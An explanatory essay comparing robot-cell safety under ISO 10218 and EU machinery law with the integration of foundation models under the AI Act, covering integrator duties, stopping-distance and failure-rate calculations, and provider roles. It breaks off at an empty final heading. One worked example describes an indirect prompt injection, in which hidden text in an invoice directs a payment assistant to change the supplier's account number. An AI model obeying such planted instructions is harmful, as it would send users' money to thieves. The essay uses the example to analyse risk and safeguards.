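# Certified components and safe systems: what robot cells teach about integrating foundation models

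## Robots, robot cells and foundation models

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that a factory uses to weld, paint, stack or assemble. Safety standards distinguish the arm, which its maker sells as a general-purpose product, from the finished installation, in which the arm holds a particular tool and does a particular job near particular people. A similar distinction exists in artificial intelligence between foundation models, which developers train broadly, and the many different products that other firms make by adapting these models or building them in. How a foundation model can affect people depends partly on what those firms build. Robot engineers have studied for decades how far a safety finding about the arm still applies once the arm is part of a larger system, and the same question now arises for foundation models.

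A robot arm designed to work beside people can fully meet the standard for industrial robots and still become dangerous when someone attaches a blade to its wrist. Its controller still limits how hard it can press or strike, but a blade needs very little force to cut skin, so nobody should stand next to the machine. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) says that a collaborative robot, the industry's term for an arm meant to share space with workers, is unsafe around them "no matter how slowly it runs" if it holds a sharp tool or part. The federation calls the belief that such robots are safe by definition a common misconception.

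The makers of these arms are open about this. *Risk Assessment*, guidance from Universal Robots, starts its list of potential hazards with sharp edges and points on the tool that can penetrate skin, which are a danger even when the arm has no defect. The integrator, who combines the parts into a finished machine, can reduce the danger through built-in settings that cap the arm's force, momentum and speed, and that restrict the tool's angle so that the sharp side stays turned towards the robot. Where those settings aren't enough, as in the firm's example of a hazardous tool, the installation needs safeguarding beyond what is built into the arm.

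### The two parts of ISO 10218

The standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes in two parts. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers the robot alone and treats it as "partly completed machinery". The scope clause, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reproduces in its web store, uses the term "incomplete machine". Part 1 sets requirements for mechanical strength, stopping, speed monitoring, limits on motion and cybersecurity, and it includes a test for the maximum force that one class of robot can exert. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the expert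 group behind the revision and works for Universal Robots, counts more than 20 required safety functions (automatic protections such as a monitored speed limit), compared with just a few in the 2011 edition. A maker that meets Part 1 has shown a good deal about its arm, but the machine is still incomplete because nobody has yet decided what the arm will hold or who will be standing nearby.

Part 2 starts from those decisions. It sets requirements for building the robot into a complete machine for a specific job, and these cover the machine from design through commissioning and maintenance to disposal (ISO, 2025). Part 2, rather than Part 1, also covers the hazards that a particular job adds, such as those of welding, laser cutting or machining.

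The introduction to Part 2 explains why testing the arm once against every hazard is not enough. The hazards of robot work are familiar, but their sources are often unique to one application. The number and type of hazards depend on the process that the robot automates and on how complex the application is. The risk also varies with the choice of robot, its safety functions, the installation, the programs, and how people use and maintain the robot. ISO concludes that it cannot list every significant hazard and gives contrasting examples instead, such as a robot handling a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, and one handling a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. Ranking these two jobs by the size of the load would put them in the wrong order, and no measurement of the arm would correct the mistake.

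The bolt and the tissues also help to explain a change in ISO's vocabulary. A *robot* is the arm with its controller and the means of programming it. A *robot system* adds the end-effector, which is the gripper or tool at the wrist, and supporting sensors and equipment, such as a camera or a weld control. A *robot application* adds the workpieces, the task program and any other machinery the job needs. The 2011 edition of Part 2 centred on the robot system and, by Nelson Shea's account, left the parts, the intended use and the safeguarding implied. The 2025 edition shifts the emphasis to the robot application, and ISO's stated reason is that the application includes the workpieces, the task program and the other machinery. If one gripper could pick up both the bolts and the tissues, the two robot systems would be identical, and the difference between a burn and no burn would lie entirely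 in what the application adds. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, still describes an industrial robot system as the robot plus its end-effector, control programs, power sources, sensors and communication links, which includes the program but not the workpiece.

The last layer is the *robot cell*, which is a robot application together with the safeguards that protect people from it. Nelson Shea points out that a cell doesn't need a fence. Safety scanners, light curtains or, in some cases, the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

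ISO doesn't use the term "collaborative robot" in either part of the standard, and says so explicitly, because collaboration between a person and a robot "relates to the application and not to the robot alone". Only an application can therefore pass validation as collaborative. The protection that makes shared work possible may be in the arm, in a separate device, or in some combination of the two. The standard is divided accordingly. Part 1 has a clause on *capabilities* for collaborative applications, including force limiting, while Part 2 has the annexes on how hard a machine may touch a person and how to validate an application that relies on force limiting. An arm with a padded gripper and a light plastic part may qualify as a collaborative application, but the same arm, unchanged, does not qualify with the blade.

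The industry still uses the old term. IFR defines collaborative industrial robots as a class of product and estimates that they made up about 4% of the 381,000 industrial robots installed in 2017. It reports that customers are confused about what a collaborative robot is and how to make it safe. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, also uses the term "cobots", but adds that they work only as part of a broader collaborative application. The wording matters because buyers can reasonably expect a product described as "collaborative" to be safe as delivered.

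### What "certified" can mean

"Certified" causes much the same trouble. People apply it to robot arms loosely, and it can stand for at least three things.

Sometimes it means only that the arm conforms to a standard, regardless of who checked it. Such conformity carries some legal weight in the EU, which published references to both parts of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a consultancy. According to an annex to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, publication means that a product that meets the standard's binding clauses is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines. This presumption applies only within the scope of the standard, and other EU laws may still apply.

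ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of this field, defines certification as *third-party attestation*. A body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user issues a statement that the product has demonstrably fulfilled specified requirements. Each statement has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, ISO does not issue certificates, so "ISO certified" can at most mean that another body checked a product against an ISO document.

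A declaration, by contrast, comes from the supplier. For machinery in the EU, it is a legal document that takes one of two forms. *Declaration of Conformity and Declaration of Incorporation as specified in Directive 2006/42/EC* (2023), from the German accident insurers' body DGUV, explains that the manufacturer of a finished machine issues a declaration of conformity, while the manufacturer of partly completed machinery issues a declaration of incorporation. Robot arms come with a declaration of incorporation. Universal Robots' *Global Compliance* (2025) notes that the firm's arms, being partly completed, may not carry European compliance markings, so a missing CE mark on a bare arm is not a sign of a problem. Under Universal Robots' *Declaration of Incorporation*, the integrator evaluates the finished application against all the directives that apply and, if it complies, may then issue the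 declaration of conformity and fix the CE mark to the completed machine.

An arm could be "certified" in all three of these senses. It could conform to Part 1, hold a certificate from an independent laboratory, and come with a proper declaration of incorporation. Those documents would all still be true after the blade was bolted on, because they describe only the arm.

### From the model to the finished product

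Many AI products are built and used in similar steps. A developer trains a foundation model and offers other firms access to it. One of those firms writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to documents and software tools, and decides what it may do without approval. A third firm then uses the product in its own business, often without having built any of it.

Robotics supplies usable names for the pieces. The model is a *component*, a part that one firm supplies for use in someone else's system. The *system* is the finished combination of components, settings, people and surroundings that can cause harm. (This is much wider than ISO's "robot system", and closer to the robot cell with its operators inside.) The *integrator* is whichever firm puts the components together, whatever type of company it is. Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 also covers factories that assemble their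 own installations from purchased parts, even if they assume that it is meant for somebody else. A company that wires a model into its own software is in much the same position, whatever the law calls it. The *scaffold* is the software that the integrator builds around the model to feed it context, split up tasks and run its tool calls.

Suppose an integrator builds an assistant to pay invoices. The model reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the order records, and schedules a bank transfer. One day an invoice arrives with hidden text instructing the model to replace the supplier's account number with a different one. If the model follows that instruction in a bare chat window, the result is a wrong sentence on a screen. In the payment assistant, the same mistake by the same model sends money to a thief, unless the integrator requires a person to approve every new account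 number. The permission to pay makes the mistake expensive, much as the blade makes a gentle push dangerous. If another firm uses the same model only to shorten press releases, the risk is closer to that of the box of tissues.

The comparison is imperfect because what an integrator adds may change how a model behaves, as well as what its behaviour can bring about. Attaching a blade to a robot arm makes the arm's force limit insufficient but does not change the limit. A model's behaviour, however, depends on the text it receives, and in a product like the payment assistant the scaffold selects or supplies most of that text. Suppose the developer's tests show that the model seldom obeys instructions hidden in documents. In the payment assistant, this finding could remain true but not be good enough, because even rare lapses are too frequent when each one empties an account. It could also stop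 being true, because the integrator's prompts and documents look nothing like those in the developer's tests. An integrator who relies on the finding needs to rule out both possibilities.

Robot cells and foundation models also differ in where they are used. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer, medical and service robots. Foundation models have no comparable boundary, and the same model may be used in a bank's back office and on a teenager's phone.

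*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated safety claim. A robot arm's maker provides assurance for claims about the arm, and somebody else has to supply the rest before people can work next to the finished machine. For AI, the matching question is what evidence about the model establishes about the finished system. The case of the blade shows that evidence about a component doesn't establish everything about the system, but it does establish something. ISO lists Part 1 among the documents whose content forms part of the requirements of Part 2, and an integrator who knew nothing about how the arm stops or how hard it can push would have very little basis for judging whether the finished machine is safe.

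## How a certified robot becomes part of a safe cell

A factory might buy a robot arm to unload a machine tool. The arm will lift steel castings off a fixture and set them in a tray. Every few minutes, an operator will walk up to an opening in the fence and swap the full tray for an empty one. A light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks one, covers the opening. The maker tested the arm before any of this was in place.

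### What comes with the arm, and what the integrator adds

The maker has shown, by meeting Part 1 of ISO 10218, that the arm has certain safety functions, such as a protective stop that a light curtain can trigger. The integrator also needs figures for these functions. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855, 2024), the standard on where to place safeguards, includes a binding annex on the time and distance data that suppliers provide. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a German guide to the control-system standard ISO 13849-1, explain that anyone who develops a subsystem under that standard must also state its rate of dangerous failures, its performance level and its category. The performance level is a grade from a to e, and the category describes how well the subsystem's internal structure copes with faults.

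The integrator needs explanations as well as numbers. Nelson Shea gives the example of an arm with an extra axis that moves its whole base. Makers now have to explain how the robot's speed limit applies while the base is moving. Without that explanation, an integrator could keep the arm within its limit and still have the tool pass a person at the combined speed of the arm and the base.

The integrator then attaches the gripper, writes the task program, and decides where to put the fixture, the fence and the light curtain. BSI's *Robotics* (2025) has clauses on two settings that depend on these choices, the payload and the position of the tool's working point. It also covers span of control, meaning which machines a given stop device acts on. If the light curtain stops the arm but not the machine tool's sliding door, it doesn't protect the operator from the door.

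All of this goes into a new risk assessment. Part 2 covers the people who commission, program, operate, maintain and repair the cell, as well as misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. For this cell, the assessment would include the operator who leans in to straighten a crooked casting and the technician who climbs inside to free a jammed gripper.

### How far away the light curtain has to be

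The curtain helps only if the robot stops before the person gets there. Engineers therefore work out how far a person can travel while the machine is stopping. In simplified form:

S = K × T + C

S is the smallest acceptable distance between the curtain and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the beams before the curtain reacts. T is the time from when the curtain senses the person until the danger has ended. T includes the reaction times of the curtain and the controller and the time the arm takes to brake under its actual load, so no single supplier can state it.

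Suppose K is 1600 mm per second, T is 0.60 seconds and C is zero. Then S is 960 mm. The integrator mounts the curtain 1000 mm from the hazard, so the cell passes with 40 mm to spare.

A year later the factory changes to larger castings and fits a heavier gripper. The extra mass adds 0.30 seconds to the stopping time, so S becomes 1600 × 0.90, or 1440 mm, and the curtain is now 440 mm too close. Someone who walks through it reaches the hazard after 0.625 seconds, 0.275 seconds before the arm stops. No part is faulty, since the curtain reacts as fast as before and the arm brakes as well as it should with that load. The original 40 mm margin allowed for only 25 milliseconds of extra stopping time. If the new gripper is also 150 mm longer and swings towards the opening, the available distance shrinks from 1000 mm to 850 mm.

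A real calculation has more terms. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the formula in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, DDS is the new name for C and depends on whether a person could reach over, through or under the detection field. Z is a supplement for the particular application that covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that lose torque. ISO has also renamed S from "minimum distance" to "separation distance". Setting the allowances to zero keeps the arithmetic simple but understates the required distance. If DDS and Z added up to 100 mm, the required distances would be 1060 mm and 1540 mm, and the curtain would have been too close from the first day.

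Pilz gives K as 2000 mm per second for a reaching arm and 1600 for a walking person. An engineer who starts with 2000 and gets a distance above 500 mm may recalculate with 1600, as long as the final answer is at least 500 mm. The engineer may do so here, since 2000 × 0.60 is 1200 mm. On a new machine, engineers can either measure T ten times and use the highest result, or add up the response time of the safety devices, the stopping time of the machine and a tolerance.

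Moving the curtain back to 1440 mm would allow for the heavier gripper, but it would also leave more room for a person to stand between the curtain and the robot, where the beams no longer detect anyone. A colleague outside might then restart the machine. In ISO's method, the integrator therefore checks, after working out the distance, whether a whole body fits inside the safeguarded space. If it does, the cell needs protection against an unexpected restart, and the reset button must be out of reach of anyone inside unless something else detects people there. If the distances are not feasible, the integrator changes the design and repeats the steps.

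### Three level-d parts in a level-c chain

A light curtain at the right distance doesn't protect anyone if the stop it triggers fails. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades safety functions into five performance levels, from a (the least demanding) to e. The level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The guillotine's safety functions need level e because the blade can cause irreversible injury, the operator is constantly at the machine, and there is practically no chance of dodging the blade.

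For robot cells, Part 2 now supplies default levels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d for the protective stop and level c for the emergency stop. Designers may depart from these defaults only with a fuller risk assessment and more paperwork.

Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failure rates, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. The bands below come from Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, who use the 2015 edition of the standard. The last column converts them into years.

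| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

In the castings cell, the protective stop depends on three subsystems in series. The light curtain detects the operator, a safety controller processes the signal, and the arm's stop function halts the motion. Suppose their dangerous failure rates are 3, 4 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each subsystem is then in the band for level d and is correctly listed as level d on its data sheet. But the stop fails if any one of the three fails, so the rates add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is in the band for level c, which is below the default for a protective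 stop, so the integrator can't claim level d for the whole function. A better curtain, with a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, would bring the sum to 9 × 10⁻⁷, back in the band for level d.

In the rare cases where the rates are unknown, the integrator can use a shortcut, which gives a different answer for the same parts. The integrator counts the subsystems that share the lowest level. According to Hauke and colleagues, up to three parts at level d make a level-d chain, and four or more make a level-c chain. The shortcut assumes that each part's rate is in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, which for level d is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. Three such rates add up to roughly 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just inside the band. Two of the parts in the castings cell have slightly higher rates than the shortcut assumes, which is enough to put the chain's total outside the band.

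The failure rate is only one of the conditions for a level. A designer also has to show that the function behaves acceptably when a fault occurs, that its software is sound, that it can withstand its surroundings, and that there are measures against systematic failures. Systematic failures come from the specification, the design or the way people use the product, and they don't show up in statistics about worn-out parts. Hauke and colleagues describe two ordinary controllers that back each other up until a power surge disables both, and hydraulic valves that stick because fine dirt has settled in the gap during a long period without switching. Because these other conditions also apply, a chain can never have a higher level than its lowest-rated subsystem, however small the sum of the failure rates.

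Adding the rates is an approximation. The 2025 guide notes that it slightly underestimates the danger when each subsystem has two channels, and that the standard allows this error to save effort. The rule also holds only if the parts fit together. Every output that calls for a stop must be a signal that the next subsystem acts on, and the wiring between subsystems must be counted as part of one of them unless its faults are negligible. There is no simple rule for parts in parallel, so the engineer usually has to assess the whole arrangement afresh. For instance, two single-channel parts side by side don't amount to a fault-tolerant design of category 3, because nothing detects when one of them has failed.

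### Hazards that have no component figure

If a casting slips out of the gripper mid-swing, it flies through the light curtain and can hit the operator even if the arm stops on time. ISO's rules on distance exclude ejected material, falling loads and the breakage of mechanical parts. Whether the gripper keeps its hold depends on the weight and surface of the casting, the shape of the jaws, the acceleration in the program and how abruptly the arm stops, so the protective stop itself could throw the casting. The integrator may need a solid guard, a slower program or a different grip, and cannot tell which from the figures for the arm or the curtain.

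A trapping point is even harder to find in a data sheet. If the arm swings to within 80 mm of a steel post, the two can trap a person, though neither would by itself, and the gap between them appears only in the floor plan. BSI's table matching Part 2 to European law links the risk of entrapment to the clauses on layout, safeguards, manual loading stations and collaborative applications, and the risk of ejected objects to the clause on end-effectors. Maintenance staff are particularly exposed because their work takes them inside the safeguards. Wanda Holbrook, a technician at a Michigan car-parts plant, was working inside them when a robot killed her in 2015.

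Trapping matters just as much in cells without a fence, where the robot may touch people and the integrator relies on limited force. IBF Solutions distinguishes between contact that pushes a body part away and contact that clamps it in place. The same arm at the same setting can do either, depending on what is behind the person's hand. Part 2 sets limits for pressure, which matter most at sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and for force, which usually matter for broad or padded surfaces. An integrator can't check either limit without knowing the shape of the gripper and the casting.

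Part 2 doesn't cover airborne noise or severe conditions, such as freezer use, that lie outside the manufacturer's specifications. If steel castings drop into a steel tray all day, the integrator has to deal with the noise by other means.

### Testing the finished cell and handing it over

Once the cell is built, the integrator has to show that it works as a whole. Hauke and colleagues distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether the result of each design stage meets that stage's requirements, for example whether the circuit layout matches the circuit design. Validation checks whether the safety function suits its requirements. Under Part 2, the integrator must check the guards and protective devices, the settings of the safety functions and, where the robot may touch people, the contact limits. An annex of about 35 pages covers how to do this.

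For the castings cell, this would mean timing the stop with the heaviest casting in the gripper, measuring the distance from the curtain to the hazard, and trying to reach around the curtain or press the reset button from inside. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues advise testing a configuration as close as possible to the one people will use. They also advise that, where possible, people who did not design the safety-related parts do the checking, with greater independence for higher required performance levels. Even when a chain consists only of certified subsystems and contains no software, the 2025 guide calls for a functional test of the complete safety function.

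At hand-over the user receives an instruction handbook for the whole cell. According to Nelson Shea, it describes the intended use, the limits on the range of motion, the installation and first set-up, and the integrator's recommended training. Fitting a heavier gripper or changing a program would take the cell outside that description, and somebody would have to redo the affected parts of the assessment. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues warn that changing a safety function at one end of an installation can affect functions at the other end that nobody has touched. They add that years of trouble-free running are weak evidence of safety after a change, since a hidden fault may not yet have had a chance to take effect.

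### Four conditions that make this possible

The method depends on components whose properties people can measure and bound. A heavy load lengthens the stop, but the arm has a maximum load and speed, so there is a worst case, and ten measurements can come reasonably close to it. The worst case for the invoice-paying assistant is much less clear. Its developer can count how often the model obeys hidden instructions in a set of test documents, but there is no equivalent of a maximum load for the documents a thief might write.

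It also depends on a defined use. The figure of 0.60 seconds applied only to one gripper, one range of castings and one top speed. Because the integrator wrote these down, a careful engineer can see that the heavier gripper is a change and know which calculation to redo. If the arm had been free to pick up anything, the curtain would have to be positioned for the worst possible load.

Engineers also need known rules for combining the figures. Approach speed multiplied by stopping time gives a distance, and the failure rates of parts in series add up. These rules are rough in places, but engineers know roughly how rough, and where they stop applying, as with parts in parallel. An integrator who connects a model to a filter and an approval step has no obvious basis for adding or multiplying their error rates, because a deceptive invoice that gets past the model may well get past the filter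 too. Machine builders have the same problem with redundant parts. They don't simply multiply the failure rates, because one power surge can disable two controllers.

Finally, someone identifiable has to check the whole cell. In the failure-rate calculation, every supplier was right about its own product, but only someone with all three data sheets could discover that the protective stop fell short. Part 2 gives that job to whoever integrates the cell. If the factory fits the heavier gripper and assumes that the arm's maker has handled safety, no one moves the curtain from 1000 mm.

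## The duties of robot makers, integrators and users compared with AI law

ISO 10218 is voluntary, but EU machinery law creates a legal duty to check the finished cell. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Act of 2024. It already applies to foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, but most of its duties for systems built on them do not apply yet.

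### The two supply chains side by side

Neither law has a role called "integrator", so the table gives the everyday role first and the legal title in brackets. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

| Role | Trigger | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer (manufacturer of partly completed machinery) | Placing the arm on the EU market | Meet the safety requirements relevant to the arm; supply assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation (Article 11) | The manufacturer; authorities can demand the documents |
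| Model developer (provider of a general-purpose AI model) | Placing the model on the EU market | Documentation, information for integrators, a copyright policy and a summary of training data (Article 53); extra duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The provider, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office |
| Robot integrator (manufacturer of machinery) | Selling a finished machine under its own name, or building one for its own use | Risk assessment of the whole machine, technical file, declaration of conformity, CE mark (Article 10) | Usually the integrator; a notified body for some categories |
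| AI integrator (downstream provider of a high-risk system) | Supplying the system under its own name or putting it into service for its own use, or an event in Article 25(1) | Risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, conformity assessment, CE mark (Article 16) | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and products |
| Robot user (employer) | Giving workers the machine to use | Suitable equipment, inspection and training, under workplace safety law | Labour inspectorates |
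| AI user (deployer of a high-risk system) | Using the system under its own authority at work | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs, inform workers (Article 26) | Market surveillance authorities |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot arm "cannot in itself perform a specific application", so its manufacturer doesn't have to meet requirements that can be met only when the arm is built into a machine. The arm's declaration of incorporation must state that nobody may put it into service until the final machine has its own declaration of conformity.

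The AI Act has no such stop. Under its recitals, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only once something more, such as a user interface, is added. But that interface can be a simple chat window, which developers of large models usually supply themselves. With nothing more than that, a foundation model can draft a contract or suggest a drug dose on the day of its release, while a bare robot arm can't unload castings.

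Machinery law and AI law correspond least closely on the duties of users. The Machinery Regulation imposes duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and leaves it to member states to protect the workers who operate the machines. Employers' duties come from workplace safety law, including a 2009 EU directive that requires work equipment to be inspected after installation if its safety depends on how it was installed. The AI Act imposes duties directly on deployers of high-risk systems. Article 26 requires them, for instance, to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

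### Why "provider and deployer" hides the integrator

Summaries of the AI Act often mention only providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

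Two of the three firms involved in the payment assistant described earlier are providers. The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the firm that built the assistant is the provider of an AI system. Article 3 has a more exact term for the builder, "downstream provider", but Article 16 and most of the other duties on that firm use only "provider". A customer who hears that "the provider has evaluated the model" could easily conclude that someone has evaluated the assistant.

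Machinery law has the same ambiguity, since it uses "manufacturer" for both the arm's maker and the integrator. In practice people can tell them apart, partly because the industry uses the term "integrator" and partly because the two sign different documents. A factory that holds only a declaration of incorporation can see that another declaration is missing. A model's documentation contains no similar sign that the system needs its own assessment.

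A firm can also be both integrator and user. Nelson Shea's warning to factories that assemble their own installations has a legal basis, because the Machinery Regulation treats anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use as a manufacturer. The AI Act's definition of putting into service also covers own use, so a bank that builds a tool to screen its own job applicants is both provider and deployer.

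### Becoming a provider under Article 25(1)

A firm that starts from somebody else's finished AI system can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1), and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. This happens if the firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It also happens if the firm substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, though it generally has to help the new one.

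*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of a change of purpose in which a company licenses a general chat system that its supplier has not marketed as high-risk. The company writes software that sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the obligations in Article 16, from risk management to the CE mark, even though it hasn't retrained anything. The paper belongs to a series from the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

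Schnurr points out that the legal trigger here is the new purpose rather than a technical change. If the company had built its own system around the bare model, it would have been the provider from the start, and Article 25 would not have mattered.

Whether a company becomes a provider is much less clear when no one builds a tool. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. The HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. Schnurr doubts that this use is linked clearly enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn a great many deployers into providers. A high threshold also has a drawback, because a comparison table can influence a shortlist almost as much as a ranking does.

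It can also be unclear whether a change counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. It depends heavily on which changes the original conformity assessment anticipated, so a vendor can influence who has to repeat the assessment by defining the original assessment's scope broadly or narrowly.

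The Machinery Regulation's test is narrower and more concrete. A modification meets it only if it is physical or digital, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The modification must also require either extra measures for stability or mechanical strength, or a new guard or protective device that cannot be added without altering the existing safety control system.

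The heavier gripper in the castings cell certainly increases a risk, but if the factory only has to move the light curtain further back, it may not have made a substantial modification, because it has added no device. If the larger gap behind the curtain requires a floor scanner, and someone must alter the safety control system to process the scanner's signal, the factory becomes a manufacturer and must itself declare the altered cell's conformity.

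### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

An integrator can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on selected examples. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the integrator becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic.

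If the original training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the model on its old invoices might use 10²⁰ FLOP, a 20,000th of the threshold. Developers often keep the original figure secret. A firm that can't find it out uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, which gives thresholds of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²². A firm that exceeds the threshold with a model without systemic risk takes on a model provider's duties, such as documenting the new training data, but only for its modification.

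The rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from duties they could hardly carry out. But it is a poor measure of danger, because it is based only on how much training a firm did, regardless of what the training changed. Prompts, documents and tool connections use no training compute, so the builder of the payment assistant has used none, however much money the assistant can move. Any legal duty to check the assistant has to come from the rules on systems.

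### Where the comparison with robotics fails

Those rules require very little for the payment assistant. Annex III does not list paying suppliers among its uses, and the assistant is not a safety component of a regulated product. Its builder is a provider with a few light duties, such as supporting AI literacy among its staff, but doesn't have to assess the finished system's risks or declare anything about it. Laws on payments or data protection may still apply.

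Machinery law has no such exempt class. Every machine within its scope needs a risk assessment and a declaration of conformity, including one that only handles boxes of tissues. A machine's category affects who must do the checking, whereas an AI system's category under the AI Act determines whether it needs a pre-market assessment at all.

Suppose a company builds a payment assistant without meaning to. It buys a general assistant, and someone in the accounts department connects it to the email inbox, the order records and the bank by clicking through a few permission screens. That person has integrated a system, probably without realizing it, whereas a factory that attaches a gripper to an arm is more likely to notice that it is building something. None of the events in Article 25(1) has occurred, because the company hasn't rebranded or modified a high-risk system and the new purpose isn't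 high-risk. Unless the result counts as a new AI system, the company remains a deployer, and Article 26 doesn't apply to it either.

Schnurr extends this to a general assistant whose supplier adds the ability to plan and use outside tools. Once a company connects the assistant to its internal systems, the assistant may take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr concludes that the rule on change of purpose is not well suited to such systems because it presupposes that somebody made a deliberate choice.

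Combinations of systems can lack an integrator too. In Schnurr's example of a hospital, four vendors supply separate AI systems for surgery patients, and each system has passed its own assessment. System A estimates the risk of an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds based partly on System C's output. The vendor of System A then releases a routine update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. System A's scores now mean something slightly different, so Systems B and C may be working outside the range of inputs on which their vendors validated them, even though no vendor has substantially modified its system.

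In a factory, the law would require someone to take charge of the combination. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole count as one machine, which has a manufacturer and needs a risk assessment that includes the interactions between them. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems go some way in this direction. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they deal with modular systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. Another firm, Arthur Cox, reports that they extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. But deciding that a combination is high-risk doesn't by itself settle which of four vendors, or the hospital, is its provider.

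In one respect, AI law requires more of the component's maker than machinery law does. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, and a model is legally presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce EU-wide risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply even before an integrator has chosen a use for the model.

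The maker of a robot arm has no comparable duty. A design flaw in an arm can recur in thousands of cells, and the maker must then correct or recall the product. But each arm can injure only the people near it, and each cell has its own safeguards. A model can help someone plan an attack without any integrator being involved, so the lesson that safety is a property of the finished application doesn't cover that case.

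Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice. DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, explains in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that the Code requires a provider to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. DG CNECT notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. The Code divides responsibility within a single company, whereas machinery law divides it between the arm's maker and the integrator.

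### What changed in July 2026

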